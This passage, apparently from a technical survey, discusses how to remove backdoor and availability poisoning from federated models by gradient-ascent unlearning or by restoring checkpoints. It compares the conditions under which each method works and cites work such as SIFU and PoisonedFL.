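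### Conditions for a successful repair

Gradient ascent can remove poison only if the operator has identified enough of it. A small share can be enough to remove a backdoor, as *Anti-Backdoor Learning* showed with 10% of the poisoned images, but the identified set must be representative of the poison and contain few clean images.

The poison's gradient must also differ enough from that of clean data. Suppose the gradient from each of 500 poisoned images has a trigger component of length 1, always in the same direction, and an ordinary component of length 1, in a direction unrelated to those from the other images. The trigger components add up to a length of 500, while the ordinary ones add up to about 22. Ascent on the whole set therefore acts mainly on the trigger.

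Small changes tailored to each image lack this advantage. In a linear classifier, suppose a correctly labelled image has a feature vector of length 1 and the attacker adds a perpendicular change of length 0.1. An ascent step on that image lowers the part of the score that comes from the ordinary features 100 times as much as the part that comes from the attacker's change, so it mostly unlearns the correct link between the ordinary features and the label.

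Finally, the total update must be limited, for example by Halimi and colleagues' ball or by a low learning rate over a fixed number of steps. The limit can't correct a bad direction, and it must allow a large enough change to undo the poison.

### Availability attacks and earlier checkpoints

An availability attack meets these conditions less well than a backdoor. If malicious participants sent reversed gradients, there may be no poisoned examples to perform ascent on. The server could subtract their stored updates, but the correction would be inexact, as it is in amnesiac unlearning.

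Even with an exact record, unlearning the attack's direction separately gains little, because reversing a reversed honest gradient gives an ordinary descent step on clean data. An operator with clean data can take that step by training normally, without the risk of overshooting. The attack may also have moved the model a long way, in which case a tight limit on the total step would prevent a full repair.

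Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in training, avoids these problems. It works best when the attack is recent and the operator can tell when it began. If an attack starts in round 1,000 and the operator notices it in round 1,050, going back loses 50 rounds of training. A sudden fall in accuracy makes the start easy to date. A backdoor may go undetected by the usual tests for hundreds of rounds, so the operator may not know which checkpoint is clean, which makes ascent more attractive. With either method, the damage will return unless the operator excludes the attackers or changes the aggregation rule before continuing.

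*SIFU* (2022) selects a checkpoint by measuring how much each participant has influenced the shared model. To remove a participant, the server returns to the latest checkpoint at which that participant's influence was below a limit, then adds random noise to mask what remains. The server needs to keep only one checkpoint for each participant who might leave. A participant who sends very large updates would reach the limit early, so removing that participant would require more training.

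*Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) argues that preparing records in advance is impractical because nobody knows during training which data someone will later ask to remove. This objection applies more strongly to detailed records of each participant's updates than to regular checkpoints, which the operator can save without predicting who will attack. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, saving a checkpoint every 100 rounds over 1,000 rounds takes about 140 gigabytes.

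None of these studies compared ascent with checkpoint restoration after an availability attack, so the case for restoration rests on the geometry of the updates. That case is weakest for a slow attack like PoisonedFL, which pushes the model a little in every round. If the attack began early in training, the last undamaged checkpoint may contain little useful training, and recovering from it would take almost as much computation as retraining.
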